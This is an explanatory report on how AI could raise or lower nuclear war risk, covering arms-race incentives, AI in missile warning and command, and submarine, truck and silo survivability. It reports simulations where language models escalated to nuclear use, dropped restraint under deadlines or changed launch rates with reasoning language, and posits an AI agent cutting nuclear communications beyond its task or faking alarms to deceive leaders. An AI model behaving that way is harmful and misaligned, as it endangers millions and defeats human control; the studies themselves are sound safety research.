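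According to Tan, monitoring could make both states safer for a while, because a leading state that sees its rival is years behind has time to be careful. Near the end of the race, monitoring could make both less safe. A state that sees its rival about to deploy may rush out its own unfinished system. If it has no system to deploy, it might consider an attack.

### Reasons to doubt that anyone would attack

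Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, describe three dangers for a country that races towards superintelligence: losing the race, provoking a war, and humanity losing control of the AI. They consider loss of control potentially the worst. They are much more doubtful about the danger of preventive war than the models above might suggest.

One of their reasons is that superintelligence doesn't exist yet, and politicians with no experience of it are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. This may be less reassuring than it was. The same paper quotes President Trump as saying in September 2026, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" He may have meant only money and prestige, but a rival government could take the statement literally.

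Hackers might also be unable to stop a rival's AI programme, and China and the United States could both answer an attack on their data centres with nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war over an activity that looks harmless. A data centre training a military AI looks much like one training a customer-service chatbot, so a government that wanted to bomb it would struggle to justify this to its own public and allies, and perhaps to itself.

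Rendall and colleagues qualify these doubts in two ways. First, the United States risked a nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, so governments might take a similar risk to stop a rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. Second, they think this would be especially likely if the rival's AI were clearly improving itself very quickly. The doubts are therefore strongest now and would weaken when B had most to fear. Historical cases of preventive attack are relevant to how far a government would go, as is the proposal to deter a dangerous AI project by threatening to sabotage it.

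Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also list preventive war among the risks of racing. They think it is most plausible when a state can't credibly promise not to use AGI to dominate its rivals. People who want their country to race argue mainly that AGI will bring a decisive strategic advantage. But if that is true and rivals believe it, the rivals have a strong reason to attack before the race is over. Aschenbrenner, for example, wants the United States to reach superintelligence first and negotiate from strength. Rendall and colleagues object that he seems to assume China would let this happen without starting a war.

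The fear may also be weaker at present than American talk of a race implies. Rendall and colleagues see little public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They also note that Washington has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports, which a government would be unlikely to do if it believed it was racing for survival. But they warn that China may feel compelled to race if it comes to believe the United States is racing.

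AI could also contribute to a war that starts over another dispute. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and the dispute over its status was dangerous long before anyone worried about AGI. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make a crisis there more likely to end in war. If China and the United States each believed that whoever controlled the chips would control the future, both might find it a little harder to back down. That could be enough to cause a war, even if China had not decided to attack American data centres and the United States had not decided to fight for technological supremacy.

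## The view that the nearer danger lies in warning and command

Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, argue that current AI could help cause a nuclear war by worsening people's ordinary errors of judgement, speeding up escalation and flooding leaders with information in a crisis. On this view, where armed forces use AI matters more than which country has the most advanced AI, and the danger would remain even if AI stopped improving.

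### From a sensor to an order

Suppose a submarine fires a missile at state B from 2,000 kilometres away, on a flattened path that takes about ten minutes. A satellite detects the heat of the launch, and computers at a warning centre work out what the object is and where it is heading. Officers check the report against radar or other sensors. If B is as quick as the US Defense Department believes China to be, the alert reaches its command centre after three or four minutes. Advisers then tell the leader what they think is happening and what the options are. If the leader decides to retaliate, the order has to reach the missile crews, who confirm it is genuine before firing.

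If the briefing takes two minutes and carrying out the order takes another two, the leader has two or three minutes to think. (The two-minute figures are illustrative guesses.) A missile from another continent takes almost half an hour, which would leave the leader about 20 minutes. A government that doesn't rely on launch on warning may have far longer. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, notes that leaders in some crises could deliberate for days or weeks.

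The United States is introducing AI first at the stage where officers assess what sensors have detected. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is likely to be a missile. In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for a system that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections that analysts might miss. As for later stages, the head of US Strategic Command told senators in March 2025 that his command would use AI to speed up decision-making, but that AI would remain subordinate to people.

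Nobody is known to have given AI the authority to launch nuclear weapons. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will keep control of the decision. Shanahan, a former US Air Force general, wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems or formal decision procedures. The American warning projects make that less reassuring, because a program used to identify missiles has a large influence on the decision even if it has no formal part in it.

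Shanahan is more concerned about AI that enters nuclear command from outside. The US Air Force alone has more than 100 separate nuclear command systems, and many ordinary sensors, networks and intelligence tools feed information into them. For example, an analyst might ask a language model to summarise reports on Chinese missile units, and the summary might leave out a source's doubts. If someone else then used the summary to brief the president, nobody in the room might know that AI had been involved. Shanahan thinks language models may pose a more immediate risk than automated launch, because governments already understand the danger of letting a machine fire the missiles and can forbid it fairly easily.

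### Automation bias and the 1983 false alarm

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine too much, even when one's own training or other evidence contradicts it. In *Artificial intelligence and the future of strategic stability*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz cites experiments by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in which people monitored instruments. Those with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse than those without one. They missed events the aid hadn't pointed out and followed its advice even when instruments that were always right contradicted it. In 2003, operators of American Patriot missile batteries trusted a system that had misidentified friendly aircraft, and shot the aircraft down.

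Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer in the Soviet false alarm of 1983, did the opposite. When the Oko satellite system showed an American attack, he told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. Horowitz thinks a nuclear war could easily have followed if Petrov had trusted it. This is uncertain, because others in the chain might have caught the error, but they would have had less time than Petrov and would have started from a report by him that the attack was real.

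Oko didn't use machine learning, so the case isn't evidence that AI makes mistakes of this kind. It matters because of what a future officer might do in Petrov's position. Armed forces might remove the officer if they trusted the system completely. More plausibly, they would keep the officer, who would find it hard to overrule the system after seeing it be right for years.

An officer who doubted an alarm would usually be right. Suppose the chance of a real attack is 0.25 per cent a year, the experts' median rate for a nuclear catastrophe in the 2024 survey, and a very good warning system gives one false alarm every ten years. False alarms are then 40 times as common as attacks, so an alarm has only about a 2 per cent chance of being real. If AI reduced false alarms to one a century, four alarms in five would still be false. An alarm is more likely to be real in a severe crisis, because an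 attack is much more likely then, but leaders are also readier to believe a false one.

A better warning system could even make a mistaken launch more likely. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is one false alarm a decade and officers recognize 99 in every 100. They mistake one for a real attack every 1,000 years on average. AI then makes false alarms ten times rarer, but the officers have almost never seen it fail and now recognize only 80 in 100. They mistake one for a real attack every 500 years on average. AI that makes false alarms ten times rarer lowers the risk only if officers become less than ten times as likely to mistake one for an attack.

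AI is also harder to train for early warning than for most tasks. Developers usually train a system on many real examples, but there has never been a nuclear missile attack to learn from. They would have to use simulated attacks, and the system might fail when a real event looked different from the simulations. An enemy might also feed it false signals or tamper with its training data. Years of reliable service in peacetime would be little evidence against either problem.

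### States that doubt their second strike

According to Horowitz, how far a state automates its nuclear forces will depend mainly on its confidence in its second strike. A state that is sure its submarines would survive has little to gain from a faster but less reliable system, while one that fears losing its leaders and most of its weapons within minutes may accept more risk of error if automation makes retaliation more certain.

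The Soviet Union's Perimeter system followed this logic. Accounts differ on how it worked and whether it was ever fully deployed. In most of them, if the system detected a nuclear attack, it tried to contact the General Staff. If nobody answered, it gave lower-ranking officers the authority to launch and fired rockets that would broadcast the order. A person would still have made the final decision, but it would have been a relatively junior officer who had just learned that Moscow wasn't answering.

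Horowitz suggests that North Korea, or even Pakistan, might be more tempted by automation than the United States. He also thinks Russia's interest in uncrewed weapons such as the Poseidon torpedo fits this pattern, because Russia's conventional forces are weaker than America's and it may need its nuclear weapons earlier in a war. Dictators have a further reason to automate, since they often distrust their own soldiers, who might refuse an order to launch. Pakistan is a doubtful example, though, because it stores its warheads apart from its launchers. It would have to give up that precaution before automation could make its retaliation much faster.

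Horowitz expects people to trust a new military AI system too much at first, then too little after it disappoints them, and eventually about as much as it deserves. The first stage is the most dangerous where nuclear weapons are involved. He and Lauren Kahn find that people who know a little about AI are especially prone to overconfidence in it, so training could help even at that stage.

Horowitz acknowledges that there isn't yet enough evidence to test his argument. If it is correct, the danger in warning and command is connected to the AI race, because a country leading in AI that got better at tracking its rivals' submarines would give those rivals a reason to automate.

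### Automated threats

A state might also automate its nuclear launch decisions to frighten other states. A leader's threat to launch a nuclear attack on a nuclear-armed country is hard to believe because fear of retaliation or the nuclear taboo could stop the leader, but neither would stop a machine.

*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) reports a survey experiment with British members of parliament and the general public. In the scenario, Russia invades Estonia and threatens NATO countries such as the United Kingdom with a nuclear attack if they come to Estonia's aid. Respondents found the threat more credible and were more willing to back down when Russia had automated it.

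The formula for standing firm shows why this could work. Suppose Britain values defending Estonia at 5 and would lose 100 in a nuclear war. Britain should then send troops only if the chance of nuclear war is below 5/105, or about 5 per cent. If the Russian president made the threat in person, British leaders might put the chance at 2 per cent and send troops. If they believed that a machine would launch as soon as NATO troops arrived, they might put it at 20 per cent and keep their troops out.

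In a real crisis, British leaders would also have to judge whether the machine existed, whether it worked and whether Russia could switch it off. Russia would have an incentive to bluff, because a fake system could frighten NATO just as well as a real one and couldn't start a war by mistake. NATO would know this, so Russia might have to show outsiders a real system before anyone believed in it. The experiment is good evidence that automation could make a threat more frightening, but weaker evidence that a government could benefit from it. A real system would also expose Russia to the machine's errors, such as mistaking an exercise in Latvia for an intervention.

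Schwartz and Horowitz point out that Perimeter was meant for defence, since it would have acted only after an attack on the Soviet Union. Some American writers want a similar system for the United States. An automated system to protect a conquest would be new and much more dangerous, because NATO troops might set it off without attacking Russia.

### How AI could prevent a false alarm

The same technology could make warning safer. Agahi explains that AI could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of earlier launches, and spot odd patterns in readings from a failing sensor. This would address a known problem, since technical faults have caused several false alarms. If the Northrop software works, operators will also have fewer false tracks to rule out.

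Faster detection could give leaders more time. In the ten-minute example, the leader had two or three minutes to think, so an alert that came a minute sooner would increase that time by a third to a half. Horowitz argues that a little more time could let leaders reason carefully instead of making a snap judgement. Tired or badly trained people make fatal errors too, and a machine might make fewer.

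Horowitz also doubts that armed forces would be reckless. They want their weapons to work, they test them heavily, and leaders don't like giving up control over whether a war escalates. The US military already struggles to adopt AI, in large part because it is hard to prove that AI is safe. He warns that too little trust is also a risk, since officers might ignore a system that correctly identified a false alarm.

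The danger depends largely on how a government uses AI. If AI can only cast doubt on an alarm that other sensors have raised, it can't create a false alarm. It might wrongly dismiss a real attack, but a state with submarines at sea could still retaliate. A state that would lose everything in the first few minutes could not, so it would want a system that raised the alarm readily. The countries that most need protection from false alarms may therefore be the least willing to make their systems cautious about raising them.

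More information doesn't guarantee a better decision either. Agahi notes that AI may be good at detecting a launch but lack the political and military context needed to judge whether it is a threat. She also points to the 2026 war with Iran, in which the US military used AI to analyse intelligence and find targets much faster than before. A strike on an elementary school in Minab on 28 February killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. She uses the case to warn against acting on AI-generated assessments without checking the intelligence behind them. A nuclear warning would leave even less time for such checks.

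### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers can't watch AI advise a president in a nuclear crisis, so they have tested language models in simulated crises. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes the most detailed of these experiments. Three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers loosely based on the Cold War rivals. One state had better technology but weaker conventional forces, and the other had stronger conventional forces and a leader who liked taking risks. Each pair of models met six times and each model also played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

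Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and chose a public signal and a private action. The two didn't have to match, so a model could bluff. Both sides moved at the same time, picking from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender through conventional fighting to all-out nuclear war. The simulation described these options in words, without numbering or ranking them. Occasionally it replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, to imitate an accident or a misunderstood order, and the opponent couldn't tell that this had happened.

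| Model | Nuclear signalling or higher | Tactical use or higher | Strategic threat or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The percentages fit 14 appearances for each model, counting both sides of its game against itself. All-out war therefore happened three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a final warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other, and a simulated accident escalated each choice to all-out war.

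Many news reports said the models used nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* reports at least one tactical detonation in 20 of the 21 games. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), from Payne's own university, applies the same figure to threats. Payne's paper gives 95 per cent as the share of games with tactical nuclear use and also as the share in which both sides made nuclear signals.

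The second of these figures may be too high. Payne seems to count any action at or above the rung for tactical use, but threatening a strategic strike is on a higher rung and doesn't require firing anything. Claude chose that threat in one game because it stopped short of actual use. A model that jumped straight from posturing to a strategic threat would count as having used a nuclear weapon. The safer claim is that in 20 of 21 games at least one side went as far as tactical use or a strategic threat.

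News coverage misreported another figure. The simulation inserted at least one accident in 86 per cent of the games, but Jacobs, in *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*, writes that in 86 per cent of them the models chose actions that went beyond what their own reasoning supported. The figure reflects the rules of the game rather than the models' judgement.

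Nuclear threats rarely made the other side back down. Payne counted 268 nuclear actions that were followed by another turn, and the opponent de-escalated after only a quarter of them. Eight of the 30 options involved giving something up, from a minor concession to surrender, and no model chose any of them, even when losing badly. The mildest action any model took was a return to the starting position, which made up about 7 per cent of choices.

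GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when a game had a deadline. In games without one, it lost every match against the other models and crossed the tactical threshold in only 17 per cent of its appearances. With a deadline, it crossed that threshold every time and won six of eight games. In one game it held back for 18 turns and then launched a large nuclear attack in the nineteenth, just before time ran out. Gemini had identified GPT-5.2's pattern of backing away from threats and predicted that it would do so again.

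Payne suggests that GPT-5.2's training had taught it restraint that urgency could override. The experiment can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from the rest of the scenario, because the games with deadlines included those about regime survival and fear of a first strike, in which more was at stake. The finding is worrying for nuclear warning whichever factor was responsible, because a missile alert combines a short deadline with a threat to the state's survival. A model that was cautious in a test without time pressure might not be cautious during a real alert.

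### The same models asked in other ways

Earlier experiments had found that language models tend to escalate. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues put several models in charge of invented countries and found that most escalated, sometimes suddenly, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, with no nuclear options, and found that the models could be more aggressive than the experts.

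A much larger test suggests that nuclear use is far from automatic. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) contains 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers varied which country the model was advising and added sentences that raised the stakes, producing 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, giving about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use.

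The share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Almost all of those from GLM recommended threats. Gemini's answers recommended nuclear use most often, but only 1.9 per cent of the time. They were also the most likely to advise against any escalation.

These rates are much lower than Payne's, but the two experiments measured different things. Jensen and colleagues asked for one decision at a time, whereas Payne's models had up to 40 turns in which to cross a threshold. A low rate for single decisions could therefore become a high rate over a whole crisis. If a model had a 5 per cent chance of using a nuclear weapon each turn, it would have a 54 per cent chance of doing so at least once in 15 turns. Payne's models were also reacting to opponents that were escalating.

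The models were also inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues asked each escalation question five times, with the options in a different order each time, and all five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of prompts. For a third of prompts, no option was chosen more than three times. Seven of the eight models recommended nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. That might be sensible, since North Korea has fewer alternatives than the United States, or it might only reflect what people write about North Korea. The benchmark has no correct answers, so it can't show which explanation is right.

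Even the language a model reasons in can change its advice. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, tested nine models on a game in which the model advises the only country with nuclear weapons. It is the last round, and launching guarantees a win with no chance of retaliation. The prompt tells the model that its leaders expect to win and doesn't mention civilians or ethics. Touchent varied whether the country was losing, level or already winning, and ran each version 30 times in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese. The table shows how often four of the models launched in English and Japanese.

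| Model | Losing: English / Japanese | Level: English / Japanese | Winning: English / Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% / 90% | 93% / 17% | 40% / 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% / 43% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 53% / 13% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 93% | 100% / 97% |

Touchent then tested Claude Sonnet in the winning position, telling it which language to reason in. With an English prompt, it launched 93 per cent of the time when reasoning in English and 37 per cent when reasoning in Japanese. Switching only the prompt to Japanese made little difference. When it reasoned in Japanese, the model often raised moral concerns about killing millions, although nothing in the prompt had suggested this. Touchent thinks the way Japanese texts describe the atomic bombings may explain this, but can't inspect the training data to check.

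Like the change of language, a small change to the instructions had a large effect. In the main test, Claude Sonnet launched in 40 per cent of the English runs from a winning position. Adding an instruction to do all its analysis in English raised this to 93 per cent. A military user might add such an instruction to make the reasoning easier to read. Even 30 runs without a launch do not prove that a model is safe, because by the rule of three its true launch rate could still be as high as 10 per cent.

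### How much the games show about real decisions

GPT-5.2 was tested in all three experiments. It launched in at least 93 per cent of Touchent's runs, never deliberately chose all-out war in Payne's games, and recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in no more than 23 per cent of its answers in Jensen and colleagues' study. A model with a fixed disposition towards nuclear weapons would have behaved more consistently, so the differences between the tasks seem to have mattered more.

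The games also rewarded aggression. Touchent designed a game in which launching was always the winning move and told the model to win. Each of Payne's games had a winner, so two models that kept the peace couldn't both succeed, and some of the instructions warned that an opportunity might not come again. A person playing a board game under those rules might well use the nuclear option too. Payne didn't run the same games with human players, so his results can't show how much more aggressive the models were than people would be.

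In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) had AI models lead two nuclear-armed countries in a border dispute. They argue that researchers don't yet know why such models escalate. The cause could be the training data, which includes much Cold War strategy, or the rules of the game, or how the models reason. The right fix depends on which it is. Real AI advisers working under different instructions might behave well if the rules are to blame, but if the cause is in the models, better instructions may help only until a crisis nobody planned for.

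The experiments are evidence about whether a model's advice is dependable enough to use, but they don't show how likely a government is to use nuclear weapons on that advice. A model whose recommendation depends on the order of the options, a deadline or the language of its notes isn't dependable, even if it usually recommends restraint. Models released since these tests may be steadier, but someone would have to show this under realistic pressure.

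AI advice could matter even if officials kept the decision for themselves. Jacobs quotes Tong Zhao, a researcher at Princeton, who thinks that very short timelines would give military planners stronger incentives to rely on AI. He adds that outsiders don't know how far the major powers have already brought AI into their military decisions. A leader with three minutes left might see a list of options ranked by a model, and automation bias would favour the top one.

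### Whether an AI system could start a nuclear war itself

An AI system can't launch missiles unless a government gives it the authority and the physical connection to do so. Without these, it would have to break into the systems that carry launch orders, because hackers can't reach the weapons directly.

Deceiving the people in charge would take much less access. Shanahan warns that a hostile state could use AI to fake a video of a leader announcing an attack, or to produce disinformation that distorts the signs intelligence agencies watch for. An AI agent, a system that takes actions over computer networks with little supervision, could in principle do the same without a state behind it. Unlike an ordinary malfunction, it could also choose when to act.

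In the invented fault tree from earlier, the yearly risk was only 0.04 per cent, because a rare false alarm had to coincide with a crisis, get past the second type of sensor (one chance in ten) and persuade the leader to launch (one in five). If an AI could create a false alarm during a crisis, only the last two steps would remain, so each attempt would have a 2 per cent chance of causing a launch. If it could also fool the second type of sensor, the chance would rise to 20 per cent. Keeping the two types of sensor on separate systems, with different software, is therefore an important safeguard. A single AI program that combined all the data would be easier to use, but an intruder would need to breach only one system instead of two.

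It is harder to see why an AI would want a nuclear war. A system with its own goals would still need electricity, chips and people to maintain its data centres, and a large war would destroy many of them. It would therefore have a reason to avoid war until it could do without human industry, which no current system can. An AI with a badly designed goal might lack this foresight, but it would then also be less likely to carry out a complicated deception.

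An AI could more plausibly start a nuclear war while doing what someone had told it to do. Horowitz notes that some countries use the same command networks for conventional and nuclear forces. Suppose country A is fighting country B over an island and sends an AI agent to disable B's air defences. The agent does this the quickest way it can find, by shutting down a communications network that also carries B's nuclear orders. B's leaders lose contact with half their missiles and conclude that a nuclear first strike has begun. They may then order a launch while they still can, even though nobody in A's government knew that the agent was attacking B's nuclear communications.

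## Could every weapon be found and destroyed, and how soon?

A state's confidence in its second strike affects how far it automates its forces and how much it fears a state that leads in AI. That confidence depends on whether its submarines, missile trucks and silos could survive an attack, and on how many of the missiles it fired in reply would get past the attacker's defences. AI would help an attacker much more with some of these problems than with others.

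### Submarines

Seawater conducts electricity, so it absorbs radio and radar waves close to the surface. Low-frequency sound travels much further, so navies listen for submarines, but the sea distorts the sound, and ships and waves add noise. *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) describes a Chinese naval study of how far away American sonar could detect a submarine in the Miyako Strait, a passage 250 kilometres wide near Taiwan. A sonar array towed behind a ship could detect a slow submarine from only 1 to 6 kilometres away. A long array on the seabed could detect it from 5 to 63 kilometres away, depending on conditions and the method of listening. Submarines are much louder at high speed, so they move slowly to avoid detection. Modern submarines are so quiet that a British and a French one collided in the Atlantic in 2009.

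Listening in this way is called passive sonar. Active sonar sends out a pulse and waits for the echo, so it can find even a silent submarine. But the submarine can usually hear the pulse from much further away than the sonar can detect the submarine, which gives it time to leave.

Stefanick works through a search that shows the scale of the problem. Five missile submarines patrol 3 million square kilometres, about the area of the waters in which he assumes Russia or China would keep them. The United States sends ten of its roughly 50 attack submarines, two to each fifth of the area. Each can hear 10 kilometres to either side and moves at 10 kilometres an hour, so each pair covers 400 square kilometres an hour and needs 63 days to cover its share. If the missile submarines stayed still, the hunters would find them all in that time. A moving submarine can slip into water that the hunters have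 already searched, so the chance of having found it after t days is about

1 − e^(−t/63).

The search takes roughly 180 days to reach a 95 per cent chance of finding any given submarine. Even then, the chance of having found all five is only 77 per cent, and raising it to 99 per cent would take more than a year. The hunters would also have to keep following each submarine they found. Stefanick assumes, in the hunters' favour, that they know which area each submarine is in, have no false alarms and meet no resistance.

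By the same formula, doubling the range of the hunters' sonar would halve the search time. AI would have to extend that range tenfold, to 100 kilometres, for them to find each submarine with 95 per cent probability in under three weeks. In *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, Sanchez (2026) examines quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI. He finds that only AI applied to passive sonar would improve detection, and that the gain would be gradual. He thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely to appear in the coming decades.

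False alarms are one reason better software might not be enough. A search over a large area involves thousands or millions of decisions an hour about whether a sound is a submarine. If software makes a million decisions an hour and wrongly reports a submarine once in a million, it still produces 24 false alarms a day. Making it less sensitive would reduce these errors but make it miss faint signals. Stefanick notes that tracking software can fail if false alarms are too dense, even with unlimited computing power.

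Pimpale expects more from satellites. A moving submarine leaves a wake that can disturb the surface, and radar satellites may be able to detect it at night and through cloud. Stefanick cites Chinese simulations in which this can work, but the chance of detection drops sharply if the submarine is slow or deep or the wind is strong. Pimpale also suggests lidar, which fires pulses of laser light into the water and could find even a stationary submarine down to 200 metres. But clouds block the light, and they cover between half and four-fifths of the Taiwan Strait. Any object ten metres across might also look like a submarine, so cheap decoys could overwhelm the system.

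Another method is to detect the distortion that a steel hull causes in the Earth's magnetic field, which sensors can do from about a kilometre away. Some developers claim that quantum sensors could do so from six kilometres, but the distortion weakens with the cube of the distance, so these sensors would have to pick up a signal about 200 times fainter. An article from City St George's, a London university, is more optimistic about such sensors and predicts that networked machines will make even the quietest submarines harder to hide.

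Pimpale accepts that satellites would reveal a submarine only briefly, and that A would need underwater drones to keep track of it. One large drone design in a Chinese study could travel 2,780 kilometres at about 9 kilometres an hour, so it could follow a submarine for less than two weeks, but submarines stay out for months. One drone would have to hand over to another, wherever the submarine was. Stefanick estimates that this would take about 100,000 drones, spaced 10 kilometres apart across 10 million square kilometres of ocean. Longer-lasting drones wouldn't reduce the number much, because the spacing is limited by how far one drone can signal to the next without being heard.

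Cost alone might not stop a very rich country. If AI brought the price of a drone down to $1 million, 100,000 of them would cost $100 billion, about an eighth of what the United States spends on defence in a year. Keeping the drones hidden would be harder. A might not mind if B noticed them, but B could then jam them, sink them or lead them away with decoys. Russia is developing an underwater drone called Surrogat, designed to imitate a submarine, with an advertised range of 1,400 kilometres, though Stefanick can't confirm whether it works.

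Cote (2019) argues that geography largely decides which countries can hide submarines and which can find them. American submarines can hide in tens of millions of square kilometres of open ocean. Russian and Chinese submarines mostly stay in protected waters near home, known as bastions, where their own side can use aircraft, mines and seabed sensors against a hunter. If a hunter needed 60 days on average to find a submarine in a bastion, and the defender needed 20 days on average to find the hunter, the defender would succeed first three times in four.

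The Cold War is the best evidence that a navy can still fail to keep its submarines hidden. Admiral David Jeremiah, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, later said that the US Navy had known where the Soviet missile submarines were and had followed those at sea. The Soviet submarines were noisy, and many had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. The Americans could also start following a submarine as it left port, without a long search. Stefanick thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain such an advantage, because Russian and Chinese submarines have become much quieter.

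He concludes that missile submarines will probably remain reliable for the next 20 years and beyond. *Transparent Oceans?*, an Australian study that looks ahead to the 2050s, warns that countering detection may become impossible. The two forecasts mostly concern different decades, so they are compatible if science advances at its usual pace.

### Mobile launchers

Finding missile trucks is closer to what AI already does well. The United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and China parades its launchers through Beijing, so there are plenty of pictures for training software to recognise them. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that AI might reduce the area an attacker has to search and bomb by orders of magnitude.

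The size of that area depends on how long ago the attacker last saw the truck. A truck that can drive at v kilometres an hour in any direction could be anywhere within an area of π(vt)² square kilometres after t hours, so doubling the delay quadruples the area. The table uses invented figures of 50 kilometres an hour for the truck's speed and 50 square kilometres for the area across which each warhead destroys trucks.

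| Time from last sighting to impact | Area to cover | Warheads needed for one truck |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 220 km² | 4 to 5 |
| 30 minutes | 1,960 km² | About 40 |
| 2 hours 30 minutes | 49,000 km² | About 980 |

The last row combines a satellite that passes every two hours with a missile that takes half an hour to arrive. Stefanick writes that satellites of various kinds can already revisit most of the ocean every few hours, and he expects the gaps between passes to shrink. Pimpale imagines a radar constellation that covers the whole world almost continuously. The United States plans to launch the first satellite of a radar constellation in 2028.

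Even if an attacker tracked every missile truck continuously, the trucks could move while its missiles were in flight. If each truck took 40 warheads to destroy, 200 trucks would require 8,000, more than four times as many as the United States has deployed. With missiles that arrived in ten minutes, the total would be under 1,000. Real trucks mostly keep to roads, which makes the attacker's job easier, and a missile that could change its target in flight would make it easier still. Faster AI analysis and faster missiles could do most to weaken a second strike by making these trucks easier to destroy.

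The defender can use cheap countermeasures that don't require equally good AI. Lalwani, drawing on work by Thomas MacDonald, mentions netting over roads and decoy launchers. In a war, B could also destroy satellites and move its trucks through the gaps in coverage. Suppose B has 200 trucks and 1,800 decoys, and A's software classifies 99 per cent of each correctly. On average, it will mistake two real trucks for decoys and 18 decoys for real trucks. A could attack anything that looked even slightly suspicious, but that could require far more warheads.

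### Silos

Silos rely on concrete for protection, and accurate missiles can overcome it. If a warhead can destroy a silo from a distance R, and half of all missiles land within a distance C of their target, the chance of destroying the silo is

1 − 0.5^((R/C)²).

When R is 200 metres, a missile with a C of 200 metres has an even chance of destroying its target. The chance rises to 94 per cent if C is 100 metres, and destruction is practically certain at 50 metres. R grows only with the cube root of a warhead's explosive power, so a missile that lands twice as close needs a warhead only one-eighth as powerful for the same chance. In a 2017 study that Pimpale cites, the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press found that modern missiles are much more accurate than those of the Cold War.

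Once missiles are that accurate, breakdowns matter more than misses. If one missile in ten fails, sending two to each silo gives a 99 per cent chance of destroying any given silo, but only a 37 per cent chance of destroying all 100 of B's silos. Sending three to each silo raises the chance of destroying all 100 to 90 per cent. A large arsenal can therefore threaten silos without much help from AI.

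However accurate A's missiles are, B can still save the missiles in its silos by launching them on warning, before A's arrive. A's fastest missiles might leave B only minutes to decide, but A also has to hit B's trucks and submarines before they can respond. If some of A's missiles take half an hour, B may detect those first and have longer to act. Pimpale thinks A is unlikely to be able to hack B's warning system outright. He suggests that AI like Anthropic's Mythos, which finds weaknesses in software, could help to confuse the system, delay it or make people trust it less. Delay would help A, but confusion could also cause B to launch by mistake.

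### Missile defence

The most detailed recent evidence on missile defence concerns Golden Dome, President Trump's plan to protect the whole United States. SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* (2026) reports that Trump promised in May 2025 to finish it in three years for $175 billion, and that the general in charge has since raised the estimate to $185 billion. In May 2026 the nonpartisan Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated that a system with the components Trump had ordered would cost $1.191 trillion over 20 years. More than 60 per cent of this would pay for 7,800 interceptors in orbit, which together could engage only ten targets at once, according to The War Zone's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*.

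The system needs 7,800 interceptors in orbit, or 780 for each missile it can engage at once, because most of them are out of reach at any moment. Sixty per cent of the system's total cost comes to about $70 billion per missile. Even if AI cut this by nine-tenths, the defender would pay $7 billion to deal with one more missile. The interceptors must also orbit so low that atmospheric drag could make them burn up within about five years, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Keeping 7,800 in orbit for 20 years could therefore mean building more than 30,000.

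The CBO concluded that this system couldn't fully counter a large Russian or Chinese attack. But a country that struck first would face only the missiles its own attack had missed. If one surviving submarine fired 16 missiles almost together, the orbiting interceptors could engage ten, leaving at least six for the ground defences. The interceptors might stop more if the submarine fired more slowly, so its captain would have good reason to fire quickly.

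All these costs are disputed. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the project, told Congress that outside analysts take the price of an old system and multiply it, according to NPR's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026). Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute has given a range from $250 billion to $2.4 trillion, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*. Guetlein may well be able to buy cheaper interceptors than the CBO assumed, but they would still spend most of their time over the wrong part of the world, so the number needed would fall much less than the price.

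### How many warheads would get through

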